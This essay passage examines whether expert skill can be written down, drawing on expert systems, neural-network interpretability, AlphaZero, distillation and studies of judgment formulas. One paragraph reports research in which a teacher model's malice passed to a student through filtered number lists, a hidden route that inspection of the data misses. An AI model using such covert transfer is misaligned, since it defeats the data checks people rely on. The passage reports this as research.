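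"Expert system" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is true only if the term covers any program that runs on readable rules, however many there are and however anyone discovered them. But Cheng's evidence for step 4 is historical and concerns the programs that people built by interviewing specialists. It shows that those programs were weaker than language models, but leaves open whether every possible set of readable rules would be. By the same reasoning, someone in 1980 could have concluded that no instruction sheet would ever teach beginners to sex chicks, because trainers had apparently never had a good one.

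The term "human-readable" raises a further difficulty, because a language model's weights and the program that runs them already describe it completely and explicitly. Every step is arithmetic that a person could do on paper, given an enormous amount of time. Smolensky pointed out in 1988 that an ordinary program can run a network, but that its symbols then stand for activations and connection strengths instead of concepts. Cheng could fairly reply that nobody can read billions of weights with understanding. The question then becomes whether a *short* or *intelligible* description exists, and mathematical limits on explanation are more directly relevant to that than the history of expert systems.

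Even if all five steps held, they would show only that the rules don't cover some of a model's behaviour, not that this behaviour is the valuable part. Correctly converting a recipe from ounces to grams is useful, for example, and a readable rule covers it completely.

The failure of expert systems still shows that specialists could not dictate enough of what they knew, as Polanyi's modest claim would lead us to expect. Smolensky complained that rule-based programs seemed too brittle to match real expertise, and that writing out the rules seemed impractical in areas like common sense. Both complaints are about the rules people had been able to write.

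People can also get rules in other ways. In the early 1990s Towell and Shavlik built hand-written rules, which could be incomplete or wrong, into a neural network and used training to correct them. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun instead extracted if-then rules from networks that had already learned a task, and tried his method on a robot arm. These projects were tiny by today's standards, so they are little help in deciding whether a large language model has a readable set of rules. But they do show that whether rules exist is a separate question from whether an expert can recite them.

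Cheng has another argument that does not depend on expert systems. He thinks Collins was wrong to treat the cyclist's problem as one of speed. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on his earlier wrist angle. Dreyfus had similarly argued that body and world continually change each other. Cheng argues that separate IF-THEN rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another, and he concludes that such a skill cannot be written down, even in principle.

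Cheng may be right that no list of IF-THEN rules will do it exactly, but people can also describe things with equations. The Earth and the Moon pull on each other continuously, so the path of each depends on the path of the other, and Newton's equations describe both. Cheng classes formulas with words as discrete tools that can only approximate a continuous world, but an approximation that predicts eclipses to within a few seconds is still an explanation by any ordinary standard. Smolensky, whom Cheng cites in support, described his own continuous and interdependent units with an equation. Language models are also a poor example of continuity, because computers store every weight and activation to a limited number of digits.

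Cheng accepts that researchers have identified some features and working mechanisms inside networks, and he values that work. But he claims that the parts will never add up to a complete account in readable rules. This claim does not support the second premise, because he does not deny that networks have parts.

### What would show that a judgment has parts?

Pointing to the arithmetic inside a network is too easy an answer. A network that has merely memorised a list of answers consists of multiplications and additions just as much as one that has worked out a general method. What matters is whether the same part does the same job in many different judgments. (Calling the judgments intuitive does not settle this, and on one view "intuition" is only a label for results that people cannot explain afterwards.)

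An example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, described in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986), makes the question precise. A language has ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald", and every sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the meaning of each sentence as a separate fact, while another might know the meanings of the 20 words and the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Both understand every sentence, so nobody could tell them apart by testing them on the whole language, and perhaps neither could explain how they do it.

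The difference appears while they are learning. Suppose each speaker has so far met only the sentences that contain "John" or "is bald". There are 19 of these, because "John is bald" belongs to both groups of ten, and together they contain every word of the language. A speaker who learns word by word should be able to understand the other 81 sentences without having heard them, while one who learns each sentence as a separate fact should understand none of them.

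Loss can also distinguish the two speakers. If an injury destroys the word-by-word speaker's understanding of "John", that speaker should lose all ten sentences about John and keep the other 90. There is no reason to expect the speaker with 100 separate facts to lose those ten as a group. Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter, but that patterns of learning and loss would be strong evidence in the meantime. An experimenter can collect this evidence without asking the speaker to explain anything.

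Evans did not think that the speaker believes anything about the 20 words in the ordinary sense. He compared a person who believes a food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The person can use the belief in many ways, for instance to protect the family or to murder somebody, while the rat only avoids the food. A speaker's grasp of "is bald" resembles the rat's habit because it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing those words. This lack of connection to the rest of what a person thinks and says may be why people cannot report such states. If so, it is not strange for a judgment to have parts that the person making it cannot articulate.

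Wright agrees that such data would matter a lot but doubts that they show everything Evans wanted. Someone could keep the list of 100 facts and add that one state of the brain plays a part in understanding every sentence with "John" in it. This would fit the same data without saying that the state carries the meaning of "John". He also points out that the rule of combination needs no inner state of its own, because someone who reacts correctly to each word in every sentence is already combining the words correctly. Evans therefore ends up with 20 inner states for a theory with 21 principles. These are fair objections to the claim that the parts have meanings. They do not count against the existence of the parts, because both descriptions include a state that is used in understanding ten sentences.

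Wright would rather start with a design. He suggests that researchers could explain how pigeons find their way home by first writing a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a direction to fly, and then finding out whether pigeons embody it. This explanation doesn't require the pigeon to know the program. He adds that the program's steps need not correspond one for one to separate states of the brain. So a researcher who fails to find a separate piece of tissue or group of artificial neurons for each step has not shown that the steps are missing.

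### Do neural networks have parts of this kind?

In 1990 Martin Davies, another philosopher, turned Evans's idea into a test for whether a rule is really at work inside a neural network even though nobody wrote it there. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains why he needed one. The behaviour of a network that sorts cats from dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well, and the network contains neither rule as a written instruction.

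He set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do. Second, when a group of inputs leads to outputs by the same pattern in meaning, a single mechanism must handle the whole group. For example, one mechanism should handle all the questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another should handle all those about the Brandenburg Gate. Third, the inputs in each group must share some property that sends them to the right mechanism.

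Drawing on Smolensky's work, Davies doubted that networks could meet the last condition. A network that represents a word as a pattern over many units may represent it slightly differently in each context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" need not match the one in "a cup of coffee", and all such patterns may have no single property in common. Without a shared property, there is no guarantee of a shared mechanism, and descriptions of the network's tacit rules would be only approximately true. However, a strict version of the test awkwardly puts such a network in the same class as a lookup table that stores every answer separately, even if the network handles "coffee" in nearly the same way each time.

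Budding proposes to relax the condition for language models. These models represent words and phrases as lists of numbers, which can be treated as positions in a space, and those with similar meanings tend to lie close together. She argues that this closeness is enough for a model to process similar inputs in similar ways, so the inputs need not share any exact property. She may be conceding more than she has to, because most language models begin by looking up one fixed list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. "Coffee" therefore starts out the same in both phrases and comes to differ only in later layers. Her weaker condition is still useful for paraphrases that use different words.

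Her evidence for a shared mechanism comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They scrambled the model's activations so that it no longer correctly completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restored the original activations bit by bit to see which ones brought the right answer back, and the results pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. They changed some weights in one of these layers so that the model would put the tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases they had not used in making it, and it mostly left unrelated facts alone.

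This is an artificial version of Evans's injury. If the model had stored each sentence separately, changing one should not have changed its paraphrases. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and gives several reasons for caution. The changes sometimes failed to spread to a paraphrase or altered facts they should not have touched. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that changing other layers worked about as well as changing those picked out by the restoring step. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stored the fact, and the edit may even have created a shared route instead of altering an existing one. The model might also have stored the fact across several layers. In her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding assesses two methods of intervening on language models and finds convincing but preliminary evidence that at least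 one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

Researchers may find a shared mechanism without being able to say what it stands for. Budding allows for structures that guide a system's behaviour but that nobody could describe in meaningful terms, even in principle. She adds that this depends partly on vocabulary, since a structure with no everyday description may have a scientific one. A researcher could still locate such a structure, change it and record which answers changed.

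## Can machines learn and pass on skills that nobody can spell out?

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that nobody can reproduce a judgment that nobody can break into steps. The engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s worked as though this were true. They tried to copy specialists by first extracting their knowledge piece by piece.

### Writing down what experts know

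MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Its builders based its several hundred rules on discussions of cases with specialists. Under one rule, if a patient had bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence that the bacteria were *Bacteroides*. Each rule had a number for how strongly it supported its conclusion, which was 0.7 for this rule. The program used one rule's conclusion as a condition of the next, and when a doctor asked why, it displayed the rules it had applied.

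MYCIN worked well. In a 1979 study, eight specialists rated proposed treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing the source of each. They found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of five Stanford specialists.

But Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, came to see acquiring knowledge as its bottleneck. Interviews were slow, and specialists would state a rule and then break it when they saw a real case. Each exception needed another rule, which could interfere with the existing ones. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each order at Digital Equipment Corporation, grew from under a thousand rules to several thousand, and the company had to keep staff just to maintain them.

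Ericsson and Simon would have expected this trouble, since recognition leaves an expert with no steps to report.

### Learning from verdicts alone

People can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how they do it. A neural network can learn to recognise faces from photographs labelled only with names, so nobody has to explain how they tell one face from another.

Kambhampati (2021), in *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*, notes that artificial intelligence developed in almost the reverse order of a baby. Computers played chess and applied expert rules long before they could recognise a face, because people could spell out what they knew about the first two but had only tacit knowledge of the third. Learning from examples removed the need to spell out that knowledge, but a machine that learns its own way of representing raw data is unlikely to reason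 in terms that people can follow, so it can't explain its decisions either. Kambhampati mentions a commercially approved system for detecting skin cancer that went wrong when a surgeon had drawn on the skin next to a harmless mole, though any dermatologist could have said that the ink was irrelevant.

He also thinks researchers now rely on examples even when they do not need to. One team trained a network to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching colleagues. This is a good argument for supplying rules when people can state them, but it does not help with tasks such as recognizing faces, where they cannot.

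Lowney notes that Collins, like Dreyfus, predicted that computers would never drive, though Collins thought the obstacle was collective knowledge, such as the customs of traffic. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has sold driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020. Its cars stay in areas the company has mapped in detail, and staff can advise a car that gets stuck, so the cars do not yet do everything a human driver does. But they cope with other people's driving well enough to show that the prediction was wrong.

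### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

Networks can also learn without human judgments. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and a network with random weights. It improved by repeating three steps.

First, the network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move, which estimates how good the move is, and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win.

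Second, a search program checks these guesses by looking ahead. It goes down one line of play after another, and at each position along the way it picks the move *a* with the highest score on this formula:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

*Q(a)* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move *a*, *P(a)* is the network's probability for that move, *N(a)* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and *c* is a constant. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network rates it highly and the search has rarely tried it. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to update the averages for all the moves that led there. During training, the program did this 800 times for each move it played, choosing moves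 mostly by how often the search had tried them.

Third, the program finishes the game against itself and adjusts the network's weights to reduce this quantity, along with a small penalty on large weights:

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log P(a)$$

Here *v* is the network's value for a position, *z* is how the game ended, and *π* is the share of tries the search gave each move. Reducing the first term makes the network better at predicting results, and reducing the second moves its first guesses towards the moves the search tried most. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the new target.

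AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. Ericsson and Simon thought that practice turns people's deliberate steps into automatic ones, and AlphaZero's training resembles that process.

AlphaZero arguably does not play by intuition, since it examines tens of thousands of positions a second. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess program that does not search ahead. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million games, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. Their program rates each legal move with the network and plays the best, without considering the opponent's replies.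 On the website Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster strength. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299, and it was sometimes slow to finish won games because it rated many moves equally good. Later that year Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched its play with a network that needed a thirtieth of the computation.

Stockfish had to search to produce the estimates, so the network learned from explicit calculation. But the finished network plays without searching, and nobody had to spell out, for the network or its programmers, why one position is better than another. Evidently, a judgment can be reproduced without anyone first breaking it into steps. A defender of the third premise could reply that somebody might still have been able to break these judgments into steps, so chess is not strictly a counterexample. The premise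 would then keep its wording but lose its point, which was that people could not copy a skill they had failed to break into steps.

Kambhampati may also be too pessimistic about explanations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that such concepts became harder to detect in the deeper layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level.

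### Passing on a skill without describing it

People usually learn skills like these from someone who already has them. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. They had articles and circuit diagrams, but Collins found that nobody got a laser to work from written instructions alone, or with help only from a go-between who had never built one. The scientists who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

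The instructions left out, among other things, the length of some wires. The laser failed if the leads from the capacitors were too long, but a circuit diagram shows only what connects to what. At first the successful builders did not know that the length mattered, so a visitor could copy a builder's layout and get the length right without either of them realizing it was important. Once somebody noticed, the requirement was easy to write down. The study therefore shows that the written instructions of the time were not enough, but leaves open whether better ones would have been.

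Programmers can pass a skill from one neural network to another more directly by distillation, in which they train one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean explained in 2015 why this works so well. Given a picture of a BMW, a teacher may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the student learns from such differences which things look alike. In one of their experiments, a student learned to read handwritten digits from a teacher's outputs without being shown any 3s. It learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. At first it answered "3" too rarely, but once the researchers had corrected for this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

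In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student model can even pick up traits that have no visible connection with its training examples. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. This student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They called the effect subliminal learning. A teacher that had become malicious through earlier training also passed on that tendency, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

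The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models, so the lists probably contained no hidden message about owls that a careful reader could decode. Training on the teacher's numbers seems to shift the student's weights towards the teacher's, which transfers the preference only if the two networks started out almost the same. The researchers also transferred a skill. They trained a small network only on a teacher's responses to random noise, using only outputs that did not stand for digits, and it could then recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits. Someone who reads the training examples to find out what a network will learn could miss both the preference and the skill.

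### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People cannot adjust the connections in their brains to match a network's, so it is less obvious that they could learn a machine's skills when nobody has put them into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

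They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which a list of numbers *v* can represent. To find candidates, they chose positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that decides such a position is probably one that AlphaZero learned late. For each position they took the line of play that the search preferred and a line it had considered and rejected. They recorded the activations at every step *t* of the good line, *z*⁺, and of the poor one, *z*⁻, and then solved this problem:

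$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

They looked for the simplest direction *v*, meaning the one with the smallest total of absolute values, in which the good line scores at least as high as the poor one at every point. Minimizing this total tends to leave most of the numbers in *v* at zero. As stated, a *v* made entirely of zeros would meet the condition, so the calculation also needs some minimum margin. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. To make accidental solutions less likely, they compared the good line with several poor ones that branched off at different points.

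This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers filtered them in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the candidates by whether they could be taught. For each candidate, they collected positions in which the same direction separated the good line from the poor one. They then used distillation to teach some of these positions to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. If the candidate was a real concept, this student should improve on positions it had not seen, and by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. With the successful ones, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 more training steps of self-play to reach.

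The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a candidate only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. The filter is a reasonable test of whether an idea is rare in human games, but it did not draw on grandmasters' judgment.

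*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the paper, names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world titles of some kind. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody named or described the concepts, or told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

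| Player (anonymous in the results) | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

One concept shows what the players were learning. In the first example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the shelter of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn from in front of its own king. The player solved none of the four puzzles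 on this concept at first and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but concede that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common. If the player did learn the concept, they learned something that neither AlphaZero nor the researchers could properly state.

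It is uncertain whether the grandmasters learned the skill, because the study was small and had no control group of grandmasters. The student networks were compared with others trained on random positions, but no grandmaster spent the same time on unrelated AlphaZero games. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves, a possibility the researchers raise, though they think players this experienced are less prone to it. Puzzles were assigned to phases at random, so the later ones may also have been easier.

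The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Because gains and losses come in whole puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the improvement much less certain, though probably still significant at the 5% level. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It gives some reason to think that people can learn from a machine by studying examples, as apprentices learn from a master, but little indication of how often this would work.

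### Where the copies still fall short

Learning from examples works unevenly. Models that have helped to settle famous problems in mathematics still make mistakes on questions about pictures that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the same five models answered every variant correctly in all four tries for an average of 85.8% of the groups.

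The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter test (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions, which looks more like gaps in a skill than general unreliability.

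Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Faisal attributes 31% of the errors to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and another 23% to miscounted objects. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with these visual questions than with text and symbols.

The exam does not show that people see better than these models overall. Its authors kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so they went looking for weak spots. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models. It does show that some easy visual questions still defeat models that can do much harder things, and other tests agree. *HumanSightBench (2026)*, a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes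 a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are bearing the load. They are visibly taut, but three leading models answered on all three attempts that they hung slack. (Elorian develops AI models of its own, and it chose the examples.)

The models more likely fail because they don't pick up some details of the picture than because machines can't copy tacit skills. If so, no amount of further reasoning in words can restore those details. Seeing that a chain is taut is hard to put into words, but a parent can explain to a small child how to count mugs without steam, and networks learned years ago to recognise faces, a skill nobody can explain. Results on scientific images fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models could run code and inspect the images as often as they liked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6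 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60%, against 59%.

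## How much of expert judgment can be written down as criteria?

Researchers can describe how an expert judges without asking for the expert's reasons. They collect many of the expert's past judgments and the facts available for each, then look for a formula that predicts the judgments from the facts. If the formula predicts well, it is an explicit account of at least part of the skill.

### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

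In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tried to reproduce the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists with formulas. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best matched the ratings. He set the weights without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared both the psychologists and their formulas with those diagnoses.

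The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's at 0.31. The advantage was small but consistent, since 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

A formula can beat the person it copies because it always treats the same scores in the same way. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate one set of scores differently on two days, and such fluctuations can only reduce accuracy. But the formula also loses any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. Goldberg's equation sets the gain against the loss:

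$$r_{\text{formula}} - r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

*R_e* is how well the best weighted-sum formula predicts the diagnoses, and *R_s* is how well the expert's formula predicts the expert's ratings. *G* is how closely the two formulas agree. *C* is how closely what the expert's formula misses in the ratings matches what the best formula misses in the diagnoses. With the study's average values (*R_e* = 0.46, *R_s* = 0.77, *G* = 0.68 and *C* = 0.08), the gain is 0.072 and the loss is 0.046. The psychologists noticed something that their formulas left out, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this raised it. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the same data, also found that formulas fitted the ratings better when they included how widely a patient's scores varied.

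Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels much of the inconsistency too. The averaged ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a formula copying them did slightly worse, at 0.33.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that the formulas had not necessarily captured how the psychologists weighed the evidence. He compared formulas of this kind with ones whose weights he and a colleague had picked at random, keeping only the direction in which each fact should count. The numbers below are average correlations with the true outcome.

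| Prediction task | People | Formulas copying them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
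| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights copied from experts' judgments, and equal weights did better. According to Dawes, the experts' contribution is knowing which facts matter and in which direction. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did.

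So people can sometimes write down the useful part of a judgment as a short list of considerations, even if nobody knows how the expert combines them. But the psychologists started with 11 numbers, whereas someone judging a short story first has to decide what to look for.

### Three ways to predict what people will like

Spangher and colleagues looked for written criteria in areas where nobody supplies the numbers. In October 2026 they released a collection of 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments of them, divided into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used judgments that people had already made for their own purposes, such as accepting a paper or upvoting a joke. (Only 16 million of these are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals, such as the number of likes a post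 received.)

They then built three predictors for each task. The first uses only programs, which check things like whether a code change passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs. The second adds written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model scores each text on one criterion at a time, and another model learns to predict people's preferences from the scores. The third, which they call the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's preferences, and it may also use the criterion scores.

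Most of the criteria came from automated searches. In one method, a language model looks at texts that people liked and texts that they disliked, proposes criteria that might separate the two groups, and tries again on the texts it got wrong. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people wrote in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

Each predictor's score is how often it ranks a text that people preferred above one they did not, with both picked at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The verifiability gap is how much the score rises when written criteria are added to the programs, and the articulability gap is how much further it rises with the full model. For upvotes on short stories, the programs scored 0.609, the programs with criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the verifiability gap was 0.056 and the articulability gap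 0.127. The full model scored 0.292 above guessing, and the programs and criteria together missed 43% of that improvement.

### How much could undiscovered criteria add?

A gap might only mean that the search for criteria stopped too soon. Spangher and colleagues estimate how much is left to find with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

$$\text{value still missing} \le G\cdot\frac{m}{1-m} + s\cdot v$$

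*G* is how much the last round of searching improved the score, and *m* is the chance that the next criterion proposed will be new. Suppose *G* is 0.5 points, where a point is 0.01 on the scale above, and *m* is 0.2. Criteria already found then account for 80% of what the search would propose next, and undiscovered ones for 20%, a quarter as much. If the undiscovered criteria are no more valuable, relative to their share of proposals, than the ones already found, they can add at most a quarter of 0.5, or 0.125 points. The second term allows for *s* rare criteria that break this assumption, each worth up to *v*.

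The actual calculations use the gain from the whole search as *G*, which makes the bound more cautious. For short stories, the search gained 1.5 points and *m* was 0.37, so at most about 0.9 points remained to be gained. The gap was 12.7 points. To close the rest of the gap, a single overlooked criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the best round of searching did.

The bound is less reliable than the main text suggests. The researchers tested it by pretending to stop each search early and checking whether the bound covered what later rounds found. According to a footnote, it held in all 30 tests, but the detailed results in the appendix show it held in 18. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round on it held in 13 of 16 tests.

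A tougher test added criteria that other published methods had found. On nine of 13 tasks, these criteria improved the score by more than the bound allowed. For short stories, the score rose by 3.8 points, about four times the bound. The bound therefore seems to describe what one search method would still find if it kept going, rather than what anyone could find.

### Which fields resist written criteria?

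The table shows one task from each field, using the researchers' own criteria. The full model does better than guessing, and the last column gives the share of that advantage that the criteria missed.

| Judgment | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers upvote a short story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Other researchers cite a paper often | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
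| Maintainers accept a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Readers upvote a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| A BBC article becomes one of the most read | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 14% |
| A US agency responds to a comment on a proposed rule | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Someone accepts an answer to their maths question | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 8% |

On average across several tasks, the criteria missed about 39% in both academic peer review and fiction, and between 11% and 15% in the other fields. The share varies a lot between individual tasks, ranging from 5% to 26% in mathematics. Programs that check an answer's correctness barely predicted whether the person who asked would accept it. A correct answer can still be unhelpful, so this isn't a flaw in the programs.

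In their introduction, Spangher and colleagues group humour with fiction and peer review as a field where criteria capture only 61% to 85% of preferences, but then call it "highly articulable". The results support the second description. Criteria captured 85% of preferences in joke upvotes, which is also the median for the five humour tasks and about the same as in coding. Humour is unusual because programs can check so little of what its criteria express.

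Even so, this doesn't show that anyone has explained what makes a joke funny. The best single criterion for jokes was "virality/shareability", and applying it takes much the same sense of humour as deciding whether to upvote the joke. A chess master who says "his king was weak" likewise leaves unexplained how to recognise a weak king. When three other language models scored jokes on the same criteria, the predictor's performance fell from 0.75 to between 0.68 and 0.70. Criteria that are clear enough for one reader may therefore not be clear enough for another, though these may suit the original model best because the search used it.

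The gap also tends to grow with the number of people who take part in a judgment, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. The researchers see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but they concede in an appendix that the number of people mostly reflects the type of judgment: one person accepts an answer, about four reviewers assess a paper, and a crowd votes on a story. The correlation therefore can't show whether the size of the crowd matters or something else about popular votes does. Criteria also missed 30% on average when people judged a whole composition, such as a paper or a story, but 13% when they judged a response to something, such as an answer to a question. The researchers spotted this pattern only after seeing the results, so it too needs testing on new data.

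### Choosing by stated criteria

These gaps matter if someone uses the criteria to choose. When the full model and the criteria picked different papers from a group as the most cited, the full model's pick had more citations 4.4 times as often as the criteria's pick did. The full model chose better on 13 of 16 tasks.

Spangher and colleagues then had language models write 18 responses to each prompt in a set, and ranked the responses with both predictors. The full model's top response ranked around the 70th percentile by the criteria, but the criteria's top response ranked only around the 60th by the full model. In fiction, selecting by the criteria favoured rising action, payoffs and dialogue, while selecting with the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people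 aim for it. They argue that selecting for stated criteria loses some of people's unstated preferences, while selecting with the full model mostly keeps the stated ones.

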